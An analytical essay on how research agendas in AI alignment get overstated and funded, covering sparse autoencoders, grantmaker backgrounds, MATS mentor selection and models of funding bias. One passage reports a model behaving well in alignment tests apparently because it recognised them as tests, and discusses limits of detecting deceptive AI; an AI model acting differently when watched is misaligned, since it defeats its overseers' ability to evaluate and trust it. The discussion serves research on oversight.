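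*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders looked promising for several uses, but simple methods did about as well. The team admits in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that "we really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results misled them at first. The improvements disappeared whenever they looked hard for a good alternative to compare against. Their work isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in it.

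A funder who had seen only the early results would have been like one who hears that a test caught 70 of 100 attempts, but not that a cheaper test caught 68. The main text of Amodei's essay praises sparse autoencoders without mentioning DeepMind's results, although it gives more weight to circuits and to the test with the flawed model.

In May 2025, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current approach, including interpretability, would make it possible to monitor a superintelligent AI with high reliability. He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers might find evidence of deception inside a model, but showing that there was none would be extremely hard because they could always have missed something. He still wanted to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

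Nanda originally wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable path to detecting deception. When he reread Amodei's essay, he saw that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim, so he apologised for the exaggeration and changed the framing.

Other critics exaggerated too. An agenda's failure can be overstated when people repeat it, as easily as its promise can. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability, but the team had announced this only for basic research on sparse autoencoders.

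By September Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". His estimate of its importance may not have fallen. For example, a 5% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and a 50% chance of cutting it by 0.2 points both give an expected reduction of 0.1 points. He asked listeners not to conclude that the field should shrink massively. But Wiblin summarized Nanda's message for the podcast as a warning that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

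The interview also contains a small example of a finding being overstated. Wiblin asked about probes that had detected "harmful intentions in an AI" 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true, but that people would be more impressed than they should be. The probes had detected that a user's request was harmful, not that the AI intended harm. The transcript still has the heading "Probes can cheaply detect harmful intentions in AIs".

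In December 2025 Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores on technical measures, such as how accurately they reproduced a model's activity. It now thought this work had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful, and warned that researchers can easily fool themselves.

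The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that correlated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the best version by comparing one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Interpretability researchers therefore did something useful for safety without understanding most of what was happening in the model.

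In its announcement, DeepMind also promoted a new agenda. It called on other researchers to join and described this kind of work as "the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability". Those claims may be right, but they need the same scrutiny as the earlier claims.

Researchers were still arguing about both agendas in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper from that year, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the autoencoders could account for about 71% of the variation in the data. This supports DeepMind's doubts about its earlier technical measures. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging research by performance on tasks will favour methods that score well over methods that help people understand the model. The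 Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, welcomes scepticism about particular claims but thinks it unwise to dismiss the whole field, because he has seen several unfashionable areas of AI suddenly become central.

Anthropic's 2027 goal is due soon. Amodei deserves some credit for setting a date, but he did not define "reliably" or "most model problems", so people may disagree about whether Anthropic has met the goal.

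### Incentives, learning or sincere optimism

Ordinary learning from experiments explains much of this record. DeepMind's researchers predicted that autoencoders would help with a particular task, tested the prediction and changed their plans when it failed. Their conclusions were fairly proportionate to the evidence, and they explained what might change their minds again.

Learning from evidence doesn't explain why researchers took so long to collect it. Linear probes already existed, so they could have made the comparison much earlier. They had also heard the objection. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) had argued that whatever one wants to achieve with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without. The critics had identified the right test, though their confidence may not have been justified at the time.

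Sincere optimism could explain the delay. People who believe in a method have less reason to look for a simpler alternative, and DeepMind's team noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards exciting and complicated techniques. Because of the optimizer's curse, a field would also fill with people who had overestimated it. But most of the evidence that researchers were sincere comes from what they remembered after changing their minds. They might also have wanted a method to succeed out of scientific hope, career interest or both.

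The effect of incentives is harder to test because they could explain both large claims and modest ones. Advocates of interpretability could attract recruits, money and attention by making large claims. But DeepMind's team could also have gained by making more modest ones, if more practical work pleased its employer. The team anticipated this suspicion and denied that it had to prove itself useful to Google. A team under pressure might have said the same, although researchers outside the AI companies had argued for a similar approach.

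A better test would compare people who saw the same evidence but had different amounts to gain. The nearest example is Amodei and Nanda, who both wrote about interpretability within weeks of DeepMind's results. Amodei, who had a company to promote, was more optimistic. But he may have known about unpublished work at Anthropic, and the two disagree partly about standards. A tool that finds most problems could meet Anthropic's goal and still fall far short of Nanda's 99.9%.

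Another explanation, from a commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that the community worshipped genius and deferred too much to Chris Olah, who pioneered the field and co-founded Anthropic. If so, the claims spread partly because Olah made them, and he need not have exaggerated them.

The evidence best fits the view that researchers were sincerely optimistic, were slow to test their claims, and learned from the results when they did. Incentives probably had more influence on which claims reached a wide audience than on what researchers believed. Business readers heard about Amodei's essay through VentureBeat, while DeepMind's team published its negative results as informal notes for other specialists. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a similar cycle in claims about what AI can do, in which researchers, funders and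 the media reinforce each other's exaggerations.

### What the insiders risked

Some of the leading researchers in interpretability lowered the claims made for it. Nanda had worked under Olah at Anthropic and helped build the field. By publishing their doubts, he and his colleagues made their own earlier work look less valuable and invited others to ask why they hadn't noticed the problems sooner. The same commenter thanked Nanda for writing openly about the change and added that "most people pivot quietly".

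The Google team was also well protected. Google paid their salaries, so they didn't have to ask for more money from a donor who had funded them to improve sparse autoencoders. The team reports having a lot of freedom to choose its direction, and many of its skills were useful for the new work. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative result at a major machine learning conference.

A nonprofit that had raised its budget by promising to reverse-engineer neural networks would have risked much more, as would a student halfway through a thesis on sparse autoencoders. The case is good evidence that researchers in secure jobs can publicly reduce their claims, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers whose income depends on one agenda can do the same. It may also make the field look better than it is, because people who change direction quietly, or never run the comparison,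 don't publish an account of what they did.

### Large claims without large budgets

The guaranteed safe AI agenda has attracted similar criticism, though no frontier lab backs it. Its advocates want to define harm precisely, build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, and prove mathematically that an AI system won't cause that harm if the model is accurate.

One critic called the agenda overrated in a short talk to academics who were thinking of moving into AI safety. A sceptical reader asked how it could be overrated when funders' reception of it was "not even lukewarm". The critic replied that the proponents' claims often seemed unrealistic, and had no strong opinion about the overall level of funding. The critic generally preferred projects that extend existing practice to ones that try to build a new paradigm.

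If the critic is right, researchers can overstate the importance of an agenda without receiving much money for it. Incentives may still play a part, since researchers with little funding may have more to gain from a bold claim than those with plenty. The agenda's advocates may also be sincere. They can check a proof about a simple system, but they have no equally easy way to find out whether anyone could model the real world accurately enough for a proof to guarantee safety.

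## When funders and hiring managers share a background

In a small field like alignment, the people who award grants and jobs have often done research similar to the applicants' and learned what matters from the same colleagues. Applicants have little need to exaggerate an agenda's importance to an evaluator who already believes in it. If evaluators overrate an agenda, it can keep attracting money and recruits even if no applicant exaggerates and no evaluator favours a friend.

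### How an agenda can reproduce itself

Suppose all of a funder's evaluators used to work on interpretability. They receive equal numbers of proposals on interpretability and agent foundations, which are equally valuable on average, and they can fund one in ten.

The evaluators understand interpretability better, so their estimates of those proposals have an error of 0.5, compared with 2 for agent foundations. They know this and correctly shrink the noisier estimates towards the average. As in the earlier example with the same numbers, interpretability gets 86% of the grants. It would still get 63% if the error for agent foundations were only 1. The evaluators haven't made a mistake, because they can't easily tell an excellent proposal in an unfamiliar field from one that only looks excellent. This becomes a problem if every other funder also knows interpretability best, because then none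 of them can easily identify the excellent proposals in agent foundations.

The evaluators could ask an outside expert for help, but most of the experts they know work on interpretability, and those are also the people whose advice they have learned to judge.

When the funder later needs another evaluator, the hiring manager looks for someone who understands the research and whose work colleagues already know. Many such people are former grantees. If the funder picks one of its grantees at random, there is an 86% chance that the new evaluator also comes from interpretability.

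Finally, the evaluators look back at their grants. If every grant has produced the same number of papers, 86% of the papers are about interpretability. It looks like the most productive agenda, although it has produced no more per dollar. The new evaluator agrees, which feels like a second opinion, but opinions are worth less when people tend to make the same mistakes. If any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n evaluators is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

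n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between evaluators' errors (ρ) is 0.5, 12 evaluators are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more evaluators can never raise that above 2. If ρ is 0.1, 12 evaluators are as informative as 5.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation in alignment.

The loop would weaken if evaluators were stricter with work they know well or deliberately funded unfamiliar agendas, and there is some evidence of both.

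### Where AI safety grantmakers come from

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had sought money from the main AI safety funders. It suspended its work in 2025 because it could no longer pay its staff. That year he looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wanted to know how many had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.

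He found six people with any such experience. One had spent a decade as a charity's chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job. Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held less relevant jobs. As far as he could tell, none of the six had made grants outside the movement. He relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, which can leave out old jobs. He also excluded people who worked on other causes, such as a Longview colleague who had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation.

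Green-Lowe had an obvious reason to think badly of these funders. His argument is about grants for governance and political advocacy, and he complains that funders prefer research to advocacy, so alignment researchers may even benefit from the bias he describes. He counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams, and about three researchers for every advocate among people working on US AI governance. These ratios are consistent with grantmakers favouring people like themselves, but funders would also get roughly the same mix on their teams by hiring grantmakers at random from the field.

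Two grantmakers who have never worked outside effective altruism can still disagree completely about whether interpretability matters. So although the census is good evidence that evaluators had similar careers, it is weak evidence about which research they favour.

Green-Lowe sent a draft to the five funders a week before publishing it. Several people offered corrections, but he thought none of them affected his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles and perspectives, and so had no universal criteria. Another said that cost-effectiveness was very hard to estimate correctly, so grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative judgments. The fund has said elsewhere that it is keen on policy and advocacy work, but that its association with effective altruism makes some of these grants hard to publicise.

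Open Philanthropy had already given the Center for AI Policy some reasons for its rejection. It doubted the group's political skills and lobbying record, and said that money for lobbying organisations was especially scarce. These are ordinary reasons to reject an applicant, and they may have been right. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me". This is sensible for someone who doesn't know Washington, but it makes the decision depend on whom the recommender knows there.

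So few people evaluate AI safety grants that a shared blind spot can matter. A Coefficient grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate them. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in November 2025. The team had tripled over the previous year, and its annual grants had risen from $40 million to over $140 million. The same grantmaker reported that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. That is encouraging if the team can recognise impact, but if it overrates certain agendas, it will also overrate the results of the grants that support them.

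### How MATS chooses mentors

In winter 2023–24, the MATS executive team chose the programme's mentors, partly by asking trusted experts about them and their agendas. MATS found that interpretability had come to dominate the programme, featuring in 52% of the fellows' presentations. It decided to reduce this dominance and to set up an advisory board.

For the following winter, 87 people applied to be mentors and requested a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 fellows. It listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, frontier labs, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. The advisers rated applicants out of 10, focusing on those whose research was close to their own expertise, and the median applicant received four ratings.

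MATS generally accepted mentor applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to counter any biases that remained among the advisers. For certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of applicants, while those working on evaluations, oversight and control made up a larger share. Interpretability mentors received more fellows on average, which partly offset this.

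With a fixed bar, a small bias in ratings can greatly change how many applicants pass. Suppose average ratings are normally distributed around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, so that 16% of applicants reach 7. If advisers rate one agenda half a point too high, 31% of its applicants will reach the bar, compared with 7% if they rate it half a point too low. MATS could correct for this in many cases, since 68% of applicants would fall between 5 and 7, but only if its own staff can tell which areas are neglected.

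MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows and fellows often choose their projects. Funders can influence more than one part of this chain. Some advisers work for grantmakers, and MATS had earlier explained that the size of its programme partly depended on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. One reader objected that outsiders could check little from statistics about anonymous advisers. MATS replied that anonymity made ratings more honest, but it later named some advisers.

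### Whether evaluators favour familiar work

MATS's advisers mostly rated people in their own areas, and experts may be too generous or too harsh towards work like their own. Studies of medical research have found both biases.

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 NIH grant applications with the committees that judged them. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better researchers tend to get more citations, so to avoid confusing closeness with quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. Some had been cited mostly by permanent committee members, and others by temporary members, who have less influence.

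Each additional permanent committee member whose work was close to an applicant's raised the applicant's chance of a grant by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality. These reviewers were biased towards work like their own, but they were also better at judging its quality. Li could estimate the quality of rejected proposals too, because many applicants had nearly finished the research and published it anyway. Judged by publications and citations, the funded research would have been 2% to 3% worse if committees had treated these applicants like those with no close members on the committee.

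The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. It also reports Li's concern that a clubby field may discourage newcomers from applying, in which case they wouldn't appear in the data.

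In contrast, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan et al., 2016) found that experts were harsher on work close to their own. The evidence came from a real grant competition at an American medical school, with 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. They worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

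Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones did, a large difference given a standard deviation of 2.6 across all scores. The most likely explanation is that experts notice more flaws.

Evaluators also marked down very novel proposals, meaning those that combined keywords in ways that few or no earlier papers had. Scores fell by an estimated 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel, mostly because the most novel fifth scored low. This comparison used only 689 of the scores, and Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. A researcher with a new alignment agenda may therefore face a sceptical panel even if its members are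 hard on their own field too.

Differences in the review process may explain why these results seem to conflict. In the medical school's competition, evaluators worked alone and scored anonymous proposals, but NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and can argue for them in committee. An expert might see more flaws in a proposal close to their own work and still push harder for it if they admire the applicant. Alignment funders usually know who is applying, so their decisions are probably more like those at NIH.

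*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) examines 16,636 reviews of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and follows the funded projects for at least five years. Reviewers' scores predicted publications, citations and online attention only if the reviewers were experts in the proposal's subject. These experts were fairly accurate when they disliked a proposal but made large errors when they loved it, apparently because they overrated work in their own area. Reviewers who had published in *Nature* or *Science* had more influence on decisions, but their predictions were no better. The foundation didn't assign reviewers at random, and nobody can observe how the rejected projects would have turned out with funding, so the researchers had to adjust for both.

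A funder could therefore trust an expert who rejects a proposal in their own field more than one who praises it. But all these studies use citations and scores for individual proposals, which are poor substitutes for what alignment funders need to know. Researchers in a close-knit field cite each other, so an overrated agenda can produce highly cited papers. Evaluators can also be strict about proposals without questioning the agenda. An interpretability researcher might reject nine out of ten interpretability proposals as weak and still spend the whole budget on interpretability.

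It's unclear how much evaluators are swayed by colleagues who think like them. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing other people's. Similar expertise among the other evaluators had no measurable effect on these revisions. Critical scores had more influence than favourable ones, so an unfamiliar agenda may suffer if even one member of a panel dislikes it. Trust between people who have worked together for years could have a stronger effect than similar expertise.

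### How a funder can bias a field by choosing whom to support

A funder can change what a field believes without changing any researcher's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the 1970s, many cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard cautiously gave the drugs only to high-risk patients, and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks rather than years.

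Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth already held his views when he took their money. He published prolifically and became influential, and other researchers adopted the quick measure he used, including some with no industry funding. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

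Holman and Bruner built a model to check that this could happen without even unconscious corruption. It has 20 researchers who want to know whether a drug is better than no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but researchers measure success in different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. In each round:

- Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better, and shares the results with others.
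- Everyone who sees the results updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- The company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods give the drug a success rate above 48%.
- There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes their place and copies an existing researcher's method.

Newcomers are more likely to learn from productive researchers:

chance of copying a researcher = that researcher's trials ÷ everyone's trials

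For example, suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials each, and the company pays each of the five it likes to run 100 more. These five are a quarter of the field, but they run 875 of the 2,000 trials, so each newcomer has a 44% chance of being trained by one of them.

In the simulations, even modest company funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced their chances further. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it could not then select researchers by method. Groups with a wider variety of methods were less reliable even without the company.

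Independent funding can make the problem worse. A public funder that supports the most productive researchers can end up giving a second grant to those who were productive because a company funded them. Holman and Bruner therefore also consider a funder that ignores company-funded trials when it judges a researcher's record. Alignment funders could have the same problem if they treat a long list of papers as a sign of merit when an enthusiastic earlier donor paid for most of them.

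*Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a discussion of what simple models are good for, presents this model as a counterexample to the idea that industry can corrupt science only by corrupting researchers. A counterexample shows that something can happen, but not how often. The model also makes selection easy by assuming that the company knows from the start whose methods favour its drug.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

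Anthropic's staff may soon become some of the largest donors in AI safety, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Early in 2026 each reportedly owned just over 1.8% of the company. If they still did, and the company were worth $1.75 trillion, the pledges would be worth:

7 × 1.8% × 80% × $1,750 billion ≈ $176 billion

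This estimate ignores new shares, which will have reduced their stakes. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes. But if a tenth of the money went to AI safety over ten years, that would be nearly $1.8 billion a year, about as much as the 13 funders in the earlier table expect to give in 2026. Other employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match their donations.

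Holman and Bruner's mechanism could apply to these donors because alignment researchers disagree about methods, productive researchers train more newcomers, and donors decide whose productivity to increase. Suppose a quarter of researchers work on agendas that Anthropic's staff like, and donations double those researchers' output. If each new generation learns from the previous one in proportion to its output, and the donations continue, the favoured agendas' share of the field will rise from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%, even if no researcher changes their mind or flatters a donor.

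The donors' views are likely to overlap. Many joined Anthropic because they believed in its approach to safety, and have since worked among colleagues who share that belief. They may favour agendas that the company pursues, such as interpretability, over ones of little use for its current models. They also have a financial interest, because their remaining shares would lose much of their value if research showed that frontier models couldn't be made safe and governments stopped companies from building them.

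One critic expects the money to favour evaluations that fit Anthropic's own safety policy and alignment research that improves its products, and to avoid groups that want the company to slow down. He would consider this worry supported if, within five years, Anthropic wealth both supplied more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits and groups that recommended binding limits on frontier AI grew more slowly than the rest. The first condition could easily be met, since in the example above the co-founders alone would supply about half the total if other funders' giving stayed the same. The second would be stronger evidence, although such groups could also grow slowly because they were less effective.

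The comparison with drug companies is unfair in some ways. Holman and Bruner assumed that the company was backing the wrong answer, but nobody knows which alignment agendas are best. If Anthropic's staff favour the right ones, the same mechanism would help the field concentrate on them. A drug company also acts as a single funder, whereas Anthropic's employees can each give to whomever they like, including Anthropic's critics. And many of them presumably want to prevent a catastrophe that would harm them too.

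Lab researchers also know a lot about the subject. They may have tried a method on models that outsiders can't examine, and they can recognise when a proposal repeats something that has already failed. Li found that the benefit of reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, and in Franzoni and colleagues' study only the experts could predict which projects would do well. A fund that excluded lab staff to stay neutral might make worse decisions and be more easily impressed by a fluent but mistaken theory of change.

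New donors could make funding more varied. By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient's grants, had stopped supporting several kinds of work. These included groups linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been associated with agent foundations. Individual donors can support such groups without worrying about a large institution's reputation. Coefficient has called for more independent funders. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

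Whether this happens depends partly on who advises the donors. An Anthropic engineer with millions to give away may be too busy at work to read proposals. If most of these donors consult the same few dozen existing grantmakers, those grantmakers will have far more money to distribute, and their shared mistakes will matter more.

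## What overstatement does to the spread of research and to neglected areas

When a funder believes an exaggerated claim about one agenda, other agendas may lose money and researchers. The damage depends on how much the exaggeration changes the way the field divides its people and money among agendas. Sometimes it moves a few people to slightly less useful work. It can also leave almost nobody working in a neglected area, one that already gets less effort than its expected value would justify.

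### What a skewed split costs

Suppose 100 researchers can work on either agenda A or agenda B. If n of them choose A and m choose B, they produce:

value of A = 0.3(1 − e^(−n/30))

value of B = 0.2(1 − e^(−m/30))

On an arbitrary scale, A could achieve at most 0.3 and B at most 0.2. Both have diminishing returns. The first 30 researchers on an agenda achieve 63% of what is possible, and the next 30 add only 23 percentage points. The best split is about 56 to 44 in A's favor, because at that point one more researcher would add the same amount to either agenda.

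| What happens | Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 56 | 44 | None |
| Funder thinks A is worth twice its real value | 66 | 34 | 1.4% |
| Funder thinks A is worth ten times its real value | 91 | 9 | 17% |
| Everyone works on A | 100 | 0 | 29% |
| Everyone works on B | 0 | 100 | 53% |

Doubling A's claimed value does little harm because the ten people who move to A would have been only slightly more useful on B. A funder who allows for diminishing returns would keep someone on B unless A's advocates overstated its value by a factor of about 19.

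A funder who backs only the agenda with the biggest claim would put every researcher on A even if nobody exaggerated. If B's advocates overstated its value by just over 50%, they could take all the money, and the field would achieve less than half of what it could have. The way a funder uses claims can therefore matter more than how inflated they are.

If advocates of two agendas both claim twice as much importance for their work, the split of people and money between the agendas doesn't change. But the extra enthusiasm may draw people and money away from other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

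Small agendas are more vulnerable. If a third agenda, C, has the same kind of curve but is worth at most 0.1, the best split is 48 researchers on A, 36 on B and 16 on C. If the advocates of A and B double their claims while C's advocates stay candid, C keeps only two researchers. The field loses just 2.3%, because most people are still doing something useful. C is the smallest agenda in both cases, but it is neglected only when it has two researchers.

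The loss is this small only because the agendas' values are added together. Suppose instead that safety requires all three agendas to succeed, and that the terms in brackets are their independent chances of success. The chance of safety then falls from 23% to 4%, almost entirely because C has lost its researchers.

Agendas can also serve as backups for each other. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail at once only 1% of the time. If they share a weakness, both could fail at once 10% of the time. An unpopular agenda with unusual assumptions may therefore be worth more than it seems when judged alone, and exaggeration that drives people away from it does more harm than the two-agenda example suggests.

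### Why some stubbornness may help

The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this problem for science in general in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If all scientists choose the method with the best prospects, nobody is working on an alternative if that method fails. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can improve how scientists are divided among methods. A scientist who joins a crowded method is less likely to be the one who succeeds, so some ambitious scientists choose less promising methods instead.

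In the example with two agendas, researchers who joined the more valuable one would all choose A and lose 29% of the possible value. If the researchers on each agenda expect to share its credit equally, they split 67 to 33 and lose only 1.5%.

But people who seek credit react strongly to exaggeration. If they believe A is worth twice its real value, 95 of them join it and the loss is 22%. The funder who made the same mistake lost only 1.4%, because it considered what one more researcher would add. Credit seekers consider their share of the total, so a big agenda continues to attract them long after extra people add little. Competition for credit therefore divides researchers well only if their beliefs about the agendas are roughly right.

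Kevin Zollman, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), used the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers to show how overconfidence can be useful. Most researchers abandoned the theory after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. If some researchers had kept working on it despite the 1954 study, they might have confirmed it decades earlier.

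Zollman's model works like Holman and Bruner's model of drug research, but without the company. If a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. For example, suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the established one is known to work 50% of the time. The new method has a 17% chance of working four times or fewer in ten trials, but a less than 2% chance of working fewer than 50 times in 100 trials. A researcher stubborn enough to finish 100 trials makes the field much less likely to discard the better method.

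Zollman found that groups did better if their members either shared less information or started with more extreme beliefs, but when both were true, the group took too long to agree.

An alignment researcher who sincerely overrates an unpopular agenda may therefore help the field. But this only works well if evidence eventually persuades people to give up bad methods. Since evidence may never settle how important an agenda is, its advocates can stay stubborn indefinitely. The agenda's popularity also matters, because while three stubborn people can keep an unpopular theory under study, 200 who refuse to abandon a popular one may prevent others from being explored.

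Shahar Avin added a central funder to this kind of model in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). His simulated scientists explore a landscape where height represents the importance of the research, and their discoveries change it. Funding the most promising visible projects keeps scientists close to places already explored. On large landscapes, the community found more important results if the funder chose some projects at random. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape, and nobody knows how many useful approaches to alignment remain undiscovered. Human reviewers can also reason about unexplored ideas, which makes them better than the model's funder at finding distant peaks.

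### Where alignment researchers work

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each agenda and lists papers and posts from the year to November 2025. The table shows some of the largest and smallest agendas.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained model | 100–200 | 33 |
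| Sparse coding | Break down a model's activity into separate concepts | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Prove that an AI's outputs meet a formal definition of safety | 10–100 | 5 |
| AI control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds form the same concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
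| Brain-like AGI safety | Study how human brains produce social and moral instincts | 1–5 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for two agents to be aligned | 3 | 6 |

Reverse engineering and sparse coding have 150 to 300 people between them, assuming nobody works on both. The three smallest agendas in the table have between 5 and 18. These are rough guesses by reviewers who weren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. Arb Research also says its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it may miss people who publish little.

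Advocates of interpretability made large claims, which some of them later scaled back, and those claims may have helped the field grow. But interpretability also attracts researchers because a student can study a small model on an ordinary computer and get results within weeks, and because frontier labs pay for much of the work. A newcomer to the learning-theoretic agenda has to learn a lot of difficult mathematics before getting results.

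We also can't tell from the numbers that the small agendas are neglected. Suppose the two interpretability agendas, treated as one, have 225 researchers, and the three smallest agendas, also treated as one, have 10. If returns diminish as quickly as they did in the example, this split is right only if interpretability could achieve about 1,300 times as much as the small agendas. If returns diminish ten times more slowly, it only has to be able to achieve twice as much. Two people who agree on every figure in the table could therefore disagree about which areas need more researchers.

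Counting agendas is even less informative. The review's website, also titled *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address corrigibility (getting an AI to accept shutdown or correction), but a single agenda may have three researchers or 200.

### How the field has changed since 2005

A genealogy of AI safety published in July 2026 covers 323 events since 2005, such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations. The share of events in foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations and broad thinking about the future of AI, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share in technical safety rose to about 60%.

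The share of events in foundations and strategy fell sharply, mainly because other work grew. The category had about six of the nine events in the earlier nine-year period, and about five in the later two and a half years. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly, so the counts partly reflect how much anyone recorded.

Changes in technology explain much of the shift. In 2005 there were no capable AI systems to experiment on, so people who worried about the dangers of AI had to rely on philosophy and mathematics. By 2022 anyone could test a language model. An agenda can also drop out of the safety statistics because it succeeds. Papers on learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but by then the methods were part of ordinary AI development and few people still thought of them as safety research.

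The decline of agent foundations is harder to explain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the agenda began, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 without having solved the problem. Supporters think the agenda is underrated because great theories seem impossible until someone finds them. They argue that few people before Newton would have expected such simple laws to explain so much of physics. Sceptics reply that intelligence may be too messy for such a theory, and that any neat one would need unrealistic assumptions. One early contributor considers the subject extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy but sees little connection to the AI systems now in development, and has "a bit of allergy to overselling". The agenda's decline was sound judgment if he is right, but if the supporters are right, it is neglected, perhaps partly because people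 like him didn't exaggerate its importance.

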